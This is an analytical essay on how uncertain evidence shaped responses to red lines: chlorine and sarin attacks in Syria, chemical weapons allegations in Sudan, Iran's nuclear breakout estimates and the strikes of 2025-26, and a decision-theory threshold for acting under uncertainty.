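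This reasoning comes from the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Third report* (2016). The Mechanism was a panel set up to identify those responsible for attacks that OPCW fact-finders had already judged certain or likely. It graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient. The lowest grade, which required credible and reliable evidence, was enough to name a culprit. Its investigators could not visit the sites, and some of the attacks were already two years old.

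### What the investigators found

Witnesses to an air strike on Talmenes on 21 April 2014 described a yellowish cloud that drifted into the olive groves where people had fled. About 200 people needed treatment and three reportedly died. Videos showed two impact sites. The investigators discarded one of them, a courtyard with a crater, the remains of a barrel bomb and several dead animals. Forensic experts thought somebody had probably made the crater by burying five to ten kilograms of explosive, and the animals' bodies looked too intact to have been near a blast.

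The evidence from the other site was much better. The Syrian government said that a rebel rocket had hit the house there and killed its owner. Experts calculated that the rocket would have completely destroyed the building, and the owner had given OPCW fact-finders an interview months after his supposed death. The investigators concluded that a government helicopter had dropped a device there and that a toxic substance was then released. Somebody may well have staged the scene in the courtyard, but a real attack had taken place nearby.

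At Sarmin, on 16 March 2015, a barrel bomb fell through the ventilation shaft of a house and released a gas with the characteristics of chlorine, killing all six members of the family inside. The government said it had flown no missions that day but supplied no records, and other sources confirmed the helicopter flights that witnesses had reported. Investigators were satisfied that a helicopter had also dropped something on Qmenas that day, but could not at first tell whether it held chlorine or explosives. They settled the question in the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fourth report* (2016), citing patients who had arrived at hospital in clothes that smelled of chlorine, satellite pictures of a patch of unhealthy vegetation at the site, and a crater that suggested a fall from more than 1,000 metres.

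The other five chlorine cases remained unresolved. In Binnish, investigators had a canister with traces of chlorine and a record of who had handled it, but the record was of limited use because they could not match the canister to any of the places where a bomb might have landed. In Kafr Zita, the government admitted bombing a house on 18 April 2014 and said a green gas had come out. The investigators could not determine whether the bomb had contained the gas or had burst a store of chlorine on the ground. Stored chlorine was at least a possible source, because the chemical has so many ordinary uses.

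Syria could have cleared up some of this uncertainty with its flight records. It first told the investigators that there were none, then wrote in October 2016 that a national committee had reviewed them. The investigators asked which units had supplied the records but had received no reply by the time they reported.

After the August findings, the White House said it was "impossible to deny" that Syria had repeatedly used chlorine as a weapon (White House, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price on the UN-OPCW Report on Syria*, 2016). Obama now had the kind of confirmation he had asked for at Camp David. He did not order a strike, but in January 2017, during his last days in office, the Treasury sanctioned 18 Syrian officials.

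### How many attacks were there?

The panel examined only nine cases, one of them a mustard gas attack by Islamic State. Schneider and Lütkefend tried to count every chemical attack between December 2012 and April 2018. They collected 498 reports, dismissed 162 as implausible or unsupported, and accepted 336. They attribute about 98 per cent of these to the Syrian government and the rest to Islamic State. At least 89 per cent involved chlorine, and roughly nine in ten came after the Ghouta attack.

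The count included an attack if it had at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones. Attacks with more sources, or with confirmation from an international body, went into two higher categories. The lowest category requires much less evidence than the OPCW-UN investigators did, and they would probably have left many of its cases open. But even without that category, more than 200 attacks remain. The count may also be too low, since doctors had little experience of chemical injuries early in the war and evidence was harder to get out of some regions than others. A GPPi update in May 2020 accepted 349 attacks out of 519 reports.

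Medical workers and first responders recorded more than 5,000 injuries and 188 deaths directly from chlorine, or fewer than two deaths for every three attacks. Each attack was a small event in a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, so the case resembles salami slicing, even though the red line set no numerical threshold.

### Two attacks that brought strikes

On 4 April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Idlib province, and killed more than 80 people, many of them children. Russia said a Syrian air strike had hit a rebel store of chemicals. President Donald Trump, who had taken office in January, acted before investigators had reached a conclusion. Three days after the attack, American ships fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase that Washington said the aircraft had flown from. The OPCW-UN panel held Syria responsible six months later.

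American officials continued to treat chlorine differently from sarin. On 2 February 2018 the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, told reporters that Syria had repeatedly used chlorine, but that he was more concerned about sarin and had no evidence that Syria had used it recently. He pointed to the 2017 strike as a warning. Later that month the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that France would strike if it had proof that Syria had used banned chemical weapons against civilians, but that his agencies had not established this. Meanwhile, Syrian forces were attacking Eastern Ghouta, where local first responders counted 19 chlorine attacks among more than 23,000 projectiles, according to Schneider and Lütkefend.

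Then, on 7 April, two yellow cylinders of chlorine hit apartment buildings in Douma, the last rebel-held town in the area. The gas sank through one building towards the basement, where families were sheltering from the shelling. At least 43 people died, and pictures of their bodies spread around the world. The rebels accepted a surrender deal the next day.

On 12 April Mattis told Congress he believed there had been a chemical attack but was still looking for the evidence. On 14 April, the day OPCW inspectors arrived in Damascus, American, British and French forces fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. In its published assessment, the US government said that a good deal of information pointed to chlorine and some also pointed to sarin. The Trump administration had used force within a week of the attack, although Mattis was sure only of chlorine. Three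 years earlier, Obama had wanted confirmation of chlorine attacks before he would even approach Russia about them.

### The dispute over Douma

Syria and Russia said that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack. OPCW inspectors entered the town about two weeks later. They found no trace of nerve agents, but in March 2019 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

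Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with how the organisation had reached that conclusion. In May 2019 somebody leaked an assessment by Ian Henderson, an engineer who had examined the sites. Henderson thought both cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Later that year WikiLeaks published an email from a second inspector, who complained that an edited draft of the interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine. Other leaked papers recorded toxicologists' doubts about the victims' symptoms. Chlorine's strong smell usually gives people time to get away, but many of the dead in Douma seemed to have collapsed close together.

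Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, responded in February 2020 with the results of an inquiry into the leaks. He said that Henderson had played only a supporting role and had lacked much of the evidence, and that the second inspector had never entered Douma and had left before most of the analysis was done. The two men might have been wrong for these reasons, but that does not settle where the cylinders came from. The fact-finders' technical case was stronger, because independent engineers they commissioned had calculated that falling cylinders could have caused the damage.

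A separate OPCW team, assigned to identify those responsible, examined the staging theory in detail and rejected it in January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. One ruptured and filled the building with a very high concentration of chlorine, which would explain why people had so little time to escape. Critics, including the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, have argued that the organisation should have given the dissenting inspectors a proper hearing. They may be right about procedure, but the evidence as a whole favours a government attack. The dispute could not have affected the decision to strike, because it began afterwards.

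### Agent or death toll?

Khan Shaykhun and Douma were both deadly, but only Khan Shaykhun involved sarin. Two lesser-known attacks help separate the effect of the chemical from the effect of the death toll. On 30 March 2017, five days before Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian aircraft dropped the same type of sarin bomb on Latamneh, injuring dozens. According to the United States, Syrian forces used chlorine in Latakia province on 19 May 2019.

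| Attack | Chemical | Deaths reported | Foreign military response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, April 2014 | Chlorine | 3 | None |
| Sarmin, March 2015 | Chlorine | 6 | None |
| Latamneh, March 2017 | Sarin | None | None |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | More than 80 | American strike |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | 43 | American, British and French strikes |
| Latakia, May 2019 | Chlorine | None | None |

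If the type of chemical had determined the response, there would have been a strike after Latamneh but not after Douma. The death toll fits all six cases better, though there are reasons for caution. Outsiders did not confirm the sarin at Latamneh until months later, so Washington may not have known about it in time, and American officials suspected that Syria had used sarin as well as chlorine at Douma. The same president also ordered both strikes. Obama did not strike after Ghouta, though that attack killed far more people than either of the two that led to strikes.

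The Latakia case is the clearest test of whether doubt prevented military action. In September 2019 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, announced that the United States had concluded that Syria had used chlorine there. Washington responded with sanctions and money for the OPCW. Pompeo told reporters that the case was different in some sense because the agent was chlorine. That was hard to reconcile with the response to Douma, though he may have been using the chemical to explain a decision that had more to do with the lack of deaths.

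Schneider and Lütkefend, writing a few months before that attack, believed that the 2017 and 2018 strikes had restored deterrence, because they knew of no sarin attack after the first and no chlorine attack after the second. They argue that a single salvo against Syria's helicopters or bomb factories in 2014 could have done the same. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because by mid-2018 the Syrian government had recaptured most of the besieged towns where it had used chlorine, and so had less reason to use it.

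### Sudan

A later American finding about Sudan brought a different response. Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. On 24 April 2025 the State Department formally determined that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024. It did not publish its evidence or say where and when the attacks took place. Unnamed American officials told the *New York Times* that the chemical was chlorine and the army had used it at least twice. Sudan's government denied the charge.

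In October 2025 the French broadcaster France 24 published the first public evidence. Its journalists traced videos and photographs from September 2024 to sites near the al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, which the RSF then held. The images showed chlorine containers beside small craters and a yellow-green cloud. Human Rights Watch independently checked the locations and, in *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025), called on Washington to publish its own evidence and on other governments to support an OPCW inspection.

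Washington had not threatened Sudan with force. Under an American law on chemical and biological weapons, such a finding leads to sanctions, and to a second round if the accused government does not comply. The first round took effect in June 2025 and included limits on exports and government credit. A second followed in the summer of 2026. TAG24's *US sanctions Sudan over chemical weapons deabte* says it also banned Sudanese-owned airlines from American airspace. At the OPCW that July, American diplomats demanded immediate access for inspectors and rejected Sudan's national committee as a substitute, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). If the chemical was chlorine, as the unnamed officials said, Washington applied the general purpose criterion without any of Obama's hesitation, but only to impose sanctions,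 a much smaller commitment than war.

In September 2026, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* reported on files from an unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence agency that seemed to show Sudanese officers developing chlorine bombs. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National (*Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry*, 2026) that making such munitions would itself break the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, agreed that the files were consistent with a weapons programme but thought there was too little information to tell whether anyone had used the bombs. Another team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi. Two of them described barrel-like objects and strange smells at al-Jaili, where about 20 workers developed breathing problems. The team found the accounts of exposure to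 toxic chemicals credible but did not conclude that chemical weapons had caused the exposure.

Several governments have since used the Convention's procedure for requesting clarification from Sudan. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said on 24 November 2026 that she was disappointed her staff had not received detailed enough information. She asked governments that held evidence to share it, confidentially if necessary.

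## How did disputed breakout estimates leave room over Iran?

Iran has enriched uranium in declared plants for most of the past two decades, and until June 2025 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could measure what those plants made. Governments mostly agreed about what was happening there but disagreed about how close it had brought Iran to a bomb. They usually expressed this as a breakout time, the estimated time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb.

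Natural uranium contains a small share of the isotope U-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. The early stages of enrichment take the most work, so a state that has enriched uranium to 60 per cent has already done most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

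### What an estimate rests on

An analyst starts with the uranium the state already has, since a larger or more highly enriched stock leaves less work to do. The analyst then considers how many centrifuges the state can run and how well they perform, and adds time for preparation, such as reconnecting machines or bringing others out of storage. Finally, the analyst guesses how the state would behave. A government in a hurry would use every centrifuge and accept that inspectors would notice, while a more cautious one might go slowly or try to hide its work.

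Inspectors with good access can measure the stock and count the centrifuges. The other inputs are matters of judgement, so analysts who read the same inspection reports can reach different figures. In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its programme in return for sanctions relief. The Obama administration said the deal would keep breakout time at a year or more for at least a decade. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group run by the former UN inspector David Albright, thought it might be only about seven months if Iran quickly reinstalled advanced centrifuges it had to put in storage. The two disagreed about how fast technicians could bring those machines back, though nobody disputed how many would be in storage.

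Albright's group has published its own estimates after each quarterly IAEA report. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024), for instance, found that Iran could make more weapons-grade uranium than it could three months earlier. By June 2025 the group thought Iran could produce enough for a first bomb in two to three days at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. A month before, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had said "probably less than one week". These figures are compatible, but American agencies don't publish their working, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies assumed a slower start or were being less exact.

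Analysts also disagree about how much uranium a bomb needs. Noronha (2024) wrote *Blocking the Breakout* for JINSA, a Washington group that favours close military ties with Israel, and assumed about a third less weapons-grade uranium per bomb than Albright's group does. Assuming less uranium per bomb shortens the estimated breakout time and raises the estimated number of bombs that a given stock could supply, even if nothing in Iran has changed.

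Most estimates also cover only the plants that outsiders know about. The IAEA lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges in February 2021, so it could no longer say how many machines Iran had. Breakout time measures how fast Iran could dash for a bomb at known sites, but Nephew (2019), in *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail*, thought a "sneakout" at secret sites was more likely, because inspectors would notice a dash within days.

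Breakout estimates leave out the work of building the bomb, partly because outsiders can measure it so badly. Enrichment needs large plants and a supply of uranium, both of which inspectors can monitor. Work on detonators or computer models of an explosion can take place in ordinary laboratories, and Noronha describes it as far harder to find. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need several months to make a weapon after deciding to do so, at a time when officials put breakout at less than two weeks. A short breakout time therefore never meant that Iran could have a usable weapon that quickly, although politicians sometimes spoke as if it did.

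### A month to break out, a week between visits

In 2021 Eric Brewer, who had led American intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, and Nicholas Miller considered whether the United States should draw a new red line. Iran's breakout time had fallen to about a month, and inspectors were visiting its enrichment plants about once a week. An American official had warned that breakout time was getting close to the "margin of error".

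A breakout estimate is useful mainly as a measure of warning. If inspectors visited weekly and Iran began to make weapons-grade uranium just after a visit, it could have up to a week's head start. Other governments would still have about three weeks to confirm the evidence, argue about it and send aircraft if the breakout time were a month, but they might have only three days if it were ten days. If it were less than a week, Iran could in principle finish between two visits. More frequent visits help, and by 2025 inspectors were in Iranian facilities nearly every day, but they do not lengthen the time available for a decision.

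A natural place for a red line seems to be the point where breakout becomes faster than detection and response. Suppose a government decides it needs a week to detect a breakout and two weeks to respond, so it sets its line at 21 days. One of its analysts estimates breakout time at 24 days and another at 18, so the second thinks Iran has already crossed. Three months later, Iran's stock has grown and both analysts cut their estimates by four days. The first now also thinks Iran has crossed, but nobody can name the day it did, because Iran has only kept its centrifuges running.

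Iran would have the same difficulty. Nephew, who helped negotiate the 2015 deal, pointed out that a state can stay behind a line only if it can tell where the line is. Since breakout estimates depend on a range of assumptions, Tehran and Washington were unlikely to agree on where the line was. Iran might cross it without meaning to, or claim afterwards that it had not meant to.

### From a year to a week or two

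Before the 2015 deal, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two or three months. The deal extended it to a year. Nephew says the negotiators considered a year a reasonable time to organise a response, but not necessarily the shortest that would work. President Trump left the deal in 2018. The following spring, as Iran prepared to exceed some of the deal's limits, his administration began to say that any breakout time shorter than a year was unacceptable.

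Nephew called this the administration's first real red line on the nuclear programme. It was arbitrary in Altman and Miller's sense, because nothing important changes when breakout falls from twelve months to eleven. Nephew also noted that Washington had already used up most of its options short of war by leaving the deal and restoring sanctions. Iran exceeded the limits on its stock and on enrichment that July. The United States added sanctions but did not attack over the shrinking estimate.

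| Date | Public American estimate | American response around that time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Months, possibly falling to weeks | Indirect talks on reviving the deal |
| April 2022 | A few weeks or less | More talks, then an IAEA censure and further sanctions |
| February 2023 | About 12 days | A reported informal understanding to slow enrichment |
| July 2024 | One or two weeks | A reported private warning about weapons research |

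Antony Blinken, President Biden's secretary of state, gave the 2021 and 2024 figures, the White House gave the 2022 figure, and Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, gave the 2023 figure. These figures were rough. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew from about 88 kilograms to 142 between early 2023 and May 2024, although comparing the 2023 and 2024 figures might suggest that Iran had made no progress.

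Iran also reacted to pressure in ways that shortened its estimated breakout time. In April 2021, after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. After the IAEA's board censured it in June 2022, it removed some of the agency's cameras. Noronha thinks Tehran was careful never to advance its programme fast enough to provoke a painful response. He adds that it had plenty of room to accumulate more uranium at existing enrichment levels, but much less to enrich to 90 per cent without risking an attack. This salami slicing worked even though inspectors were measuring most of the steps.

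There is little sign that doubt about the estimates held Washington back. Officials announced the shrinking numbers themselves, and none of them argued that the range between 12 days and a few weeks was too wide to act on. Their restraint was consistent with Biden's red line. He had promised that Iran would never acquire a nuclear weapon, and his officials said that Iran had not decided to build one. In February 2023, two days before Kahl gave his figure, the CIA director, William Burns, said that he did not believe Iran's supreme leader had restarted the weapons programme halted in 2003. The two statements were consistent, because Iran could be days from having the material for a weapon and still, on the American reading, not have crossed the line.

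So most of the room to dispute whether Iran had crossed a red line came from the gap between having the material for a weapon and having one, and only a little came from the spread of breakout estimates. The evidence about a weapon was also weaker than the evidence about material. Noronha reports that in June 2024 American and Israeli officials disclosed Iranian computer modelling that could help in designing a weapon. The next month, the American director of national intelligence left out the State Department's longstanding statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device. The new text said that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position" it to produce one if it chose to. People could cite the change as evidence of a crossing, or cite "if it chooses" as a reason to wait.

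### The judgement of March 2025 and the war in June

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, told the Senate intelligence committee that US intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was at its highest level and was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Public talk of nuclear weapons, long taboo in Iran, had become more common, she said, and was probably emboldening those who wanted them.

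American and Iranian negotiators began talks in April. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations, the rules that let inspectors account for nuclear material. It cited years of poor cooperation over undeclared material and sites, and did not claim that Iran was building a bomb. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning.

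Netanyahu said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn it into weapons. He said Iran could produce a bomb within a year, perhaps within a few months, if nobody stopped it. The uranium claim was easy to check against IAEA data, but the evidence for the new steps came from Israeli intelligence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Israel had shared this intelligence with American officials beforehand and that they were not persuaded Iran had decided to build a bomb. CNN's sources said Iran was up to three years from being able to make a weapon and deliver it to a target.

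Officials in Washington soon gave a wide range of estimates. Gabbard wrote on 20 June that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish one. The day before, the White House press secretary had put the time at a couple of weeks. According to a May 2026 Reuters report, carried by Ynet as *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, American agencies had concluded before the war that Iran would probably need three to six months to enrich the uranium and build a bomb.

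Some of these differences arise because the speakers were timing different things. Iran would need days or a week to produce the uranium, three to six months to build a bomb of some kind, and up to three years to build one it could deliver. But the press secretary said Iran could complete the weapon itself in a couple of weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' estimate.

Trump did not try to reconcile the figures. When a reporter reminded him on 17 June of Gabbard's testimony, he replied, "I don't care what she said", and added that he thought Iran had been very close to a bomb. Three days later he said she was wrong. On 22 June American aircraft and a submarine struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was asked that day whether there was intelligence that Khamenei had ordered a weapon. He called the question irrelevant because, he said, Iran had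 everything it needed to build one.

Rubio's answer explains more than Trump's. Trump had often said only that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but Rubio treated having the means to make one as equivalent, much as Netanyahu had in 2012. By that standard, the IAEA's figures were nearly enough by themselves to show that Iran had crossed the line. The administration no longer had to establish what Khamenei had decided, a dispute it might have lost on the evidence.

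Israel may have been right about the preparations, and the Americans may have set their standard of proof too high. Intelligence agencies tend to miss small-scale research. Still, neither government has published evidence that Khamenei had ordered a bomb.

Trump attacked Iran despite contested intelligence, but this doesn't show that he cared less about proof than his predecessors did, because attacking had also become less dangerous. Noronha had written in August 2024 that if Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, Iran would struggle to deter a strike. Israel did so that autumn and also destroyed many of Iran's air defences. When Trump ordered the American strikes, Israel had been bombing Iran for more than a week and largely controlled its airspace. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had also tripled in a year. The nuclear danger, the risk of attacking and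 the president had all changed since Biden held back, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

### How much did the strikes destroy?

Within hours Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" the enrichment facilities. Two days later CNN and other outlets reported a preliminary DIA assessment that the strikes had set Iran back only a few months. The White House called the assessment wrong, and officials stressed that analysts had low confidence in it. John Ratcliffe, Burns's successor at the CIA, then said new intelligence showed that several key facilities had been destroyed and Iran would need years to rebuild them. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman put the setback at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching again within months.

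These speakers were again estimating how long different things would take. Iran might need years to rebuild three large plants but only months to set up a smaller one, which could be enough if it started with uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The state of the buildings was easier to judge than what had happened to the uranium, because satellites could photograph at least the surface damage.

Later estimates were closer to the DIA's early view. Ynet reported that before the strikes, American agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb. After the strikes, they raised that estimate by six months, to between nine and twelve. Ynet also reported that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Trump was therefore largely right about the plants, but he overstated how much their loss would delay a bomb.

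### Losing count of the uranium

Until the war, inspectors had a good count of Iran's enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, and inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it. By the agency's measure, this was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. A year later, the agency could not provide any information on the stock's size, composition or whereabouts.

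The inspectors stopped work when the bombing began and left Iran by the end of June. In July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo in September on procedures for restoring it, but Iran terminated that agreement in November after a critical resolution by the IAEA's board. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors returned to most of the facilities that had not been bombed. Iran gave them no access to the bombed ones, including those where it had kept its enriched uranium. The agency aims to be able to detect within one month if a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, so its check on Iran's stock was overdue by the end of July 2025.

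The strikes had therefore lengthened the likely time Iran would need to build a bomb, but they had also made that time much harder to estimate, because analysts no longer knew how much uranium Iran could recover or how many centrifuges still worked. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* noted in late 2025 that the stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium had probably survived and that Iranian officials said they were no longer enriching, but inspectors could not confirm either point.

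Early in 2026, satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The vehicles might have been moving uranium, clearing rubble or protecting the entrance against another raid. When the IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, Iran replied that they had been the target of illegal attacks.

By then Trump had massed forces in the region and was threatening to strike again. American and Iranian officials held three rounds of indirect talks in February. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, later said that in the first round the Iranians had told him without embarrassment that they had 460 kilograms at 60 per cent, enough for 11 bombs. The IAEA's last estimate was 19 kilograms lower. Radio Svoboda inferred in a Russian-language report, *Уиткофф*, that the uranium was still under Iranian control. But Witkoff was defending a war when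 he said this, and the Iranians may have been bluffing, so the figure can't replace an inspection.

On 27 February the IAEA told its members that verification was urgent, and the next day the United States and Israel attacked. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters story published the day before the attack, noted that Washington could use such findings to support its accusation that Iran was hiding things. The IAEA's report is very unlikely to have caused the war, since the forces were already in place. But uncertainty about Iran's uranium stock gave Washington an argument for attacking, whereas in Syria in 2013 officials had cited uncertainty as a reason to wait.

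### An estimate that did not move

Two months into the war that began in February, American agencies still thought Iran would need nine to twelve months to build a bomb, according to Ynet. American forces had mostly struck conventional military targets and Iran's leadership, though Israel had also hit several nuclear sites. Brewer, by then at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, was not surprised by the estimate. He said that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in underground sites that American bombs could not reach. Officials considered sending troops to seize the uranium at Isfahan.

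The true delay may be longer. Albright argues that Israel's killing of leading nuclear scientists has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. Rubio and others say Iran is less able to protect its sites if it tries to rush to a bomb. The sources behind the estimate described a broad consensus among the agencies but acknowledged occasional outliers. They did not say how well anyone could judge the condition of the stock.

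A truce on 7 April ended the most intense fighting. In June, American officials read reporters the text of a draft memorandum that would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). By late August, Trump was saying that Washington was not negotiating (Ben Ari, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, 2026). In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported that a new study had raised alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, and that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike it.

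That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Grossi told the Council in October that his agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at any of the bombed facilities, as Fakti.bg's *IAEA* reports. This is some evidence against a quick revival of the old plants, but it reveals much less about the uranium or the new plant at Isfahan, whose exact location the agency still does not know. RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) adds that Grossi warned the Council that satellite monitoring was no substitute for access on the ground.

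On 13 November the agency reported again that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, though it had not found that Iran had done so. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that inspectors had also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Grossi had said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the highly enriched stock was still where it had been before the 2025 strikes, but that is weak evidence for the size of a stock that inspectors used to measure to a tenth of a kilogram.

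Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is ambiguous. A government secretly preparing to enrich the uranium further would keep them out, but so might one that only feared another attack, since inspectors who confirm where the uranium is also reveal its location to an attacker. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and its suspicions grew when the State Department offered $20 million for information about its nuclear work. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Iran told the agency that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while Trump was threatening its facilities. Because both kinds of government would probably refuse, the refusal is only weak evidence of Iran's guilt, though it does make a real diversion harder to detect.

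The day before the November report, Trump suggested that he did not need a deal with Iran to end the war. Later that month, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. If Iran did start to enrich it further, the first warning would probably have to come from an intelligence agency, and the public would have no recent inspection to check it against.

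## How sure should a leader be before acting?

A leader who receives such a warning will probably have to decide without certainty. Waxman (2009), in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons of Mass Destruction*, treats uncertainty about hostile states' weapons as inevitable and asks what level of certainty is reasonable. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is one way to answer this.

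### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the other side has crossed a red line. If it has, a response brings a benefit B, perhaps by preventing further attacks. If it has not, the response brings an added harm F, because it punishes a state that kept to the terms. Either way the response costs K, which covers money, casualties and the risk of a wider war. All three are differences from doing nothing, in the same units. Acting is better than not acting when

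pB > (1 − p)F + K

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (F + K) / (F + B)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. With B at 10 and F at 6, a response that costs 1 makes sense if the probability of a crossing is above 0.44. If the response costs 6, the threshold is 0.75. If it costs 10, K equals B and the threshold is 1, so even a leader who is certain of the crossing gains nothing by responding. The same is true at any higher cost.

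Fear of a mistake cannot by itself raise the threshold to 1. If K is 1 and F rises from 6 to 600, the threshold climbs only to 0.985. Strong enough evidence will therefore always satisfy a leader whose only worry is hitting an innocent state, but no evidence will persuade one who thinks the response would do more harm than good even against a guilty state.

Courts weigh errors in a similar way. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, and K is zero, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

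A large enough danger lowers the threshold. Brookings (2016) quotes the Bush administration's doctrine that a greater threat makes a more compelling case for acting "even if uncertainty remains". In the formula, a greater threat means a larger B. With F and K both at 6, raising B from 10 to 30 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.33. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but a government that expects a quick, easy war will set K too low and act on too little evidence.

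The formula does not supply the values of B, F and K. Manik Suri, writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, argues that technical tools cannot settle the right standard of proof, because that depends on human judgement about competing risks. Two leaders who accept the same evidence can therefore honestly differ on whether to act.

The same leader may also need different amounts of proof on different occasions. According to *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013), Obama sent commandos to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in 2011 although he put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living there at about fifty-fifty. Two years later his officials wanted an "airtight" case about sarin in Syria. The two standards could be consistent, since a single night raid risked much less than entering a civil war.

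### How evidence moves the probability

New evidence multiplies the odds of a crossing by the evidence's likelihood ratio. Suppose a leader starts at even odds and receives blood tests that come back positive 60 per cent of the time after a chemical attack and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. The ratio is 3, so a positive result raises the probability of an attack to 0.75. If someone may have tampered with the samples, the false positive rate might double to 40 per cent. The ratio would then be 1.5, and a positive result would raise the probability to only 0.6.

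A violator can achieve the same thing by keeping inspectors away until the traces fade. If only 30 per cent of tests then come back positive after a real attack, the ratio is again 1.5. *Deception by Design* (2015), a study of how attackers detect decoys on computer networks, describes the extreme case, in which evidence is useless because it is equally likely whether or not there is a deception.

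The violator can avoid a response by keeping p below the threshold, without convincing anyone of its innocence. With B at 10 and F at 6, a probability of 0.75 justifies any response that costs less than 6, while 0.6 justifies only those that cost less than 3.6. Spoiling the evidence enough to lower p from 0.75 to 0.6 therefore saves the violator only from responses that cost between 3.6 and 6. Violators rarely know what a response would cost the other side, and shelling a site or delaying a visit takes little effort, so they have good reason to try. The tactic can backfire if the leader treats the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

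The same calculation shows how strong the evidence has to be. Kaplow (2024) argues that likelihood ratios can clarify legal standards of proof, and they also clarify the standard for enforcing red lines. A leader who starts at even odds needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above (F + K) / (B − K) before acting.

| Cost of responding (K) | Decision threshold | Likelihood ratio needed from even odds |
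|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | No ratio is enough |

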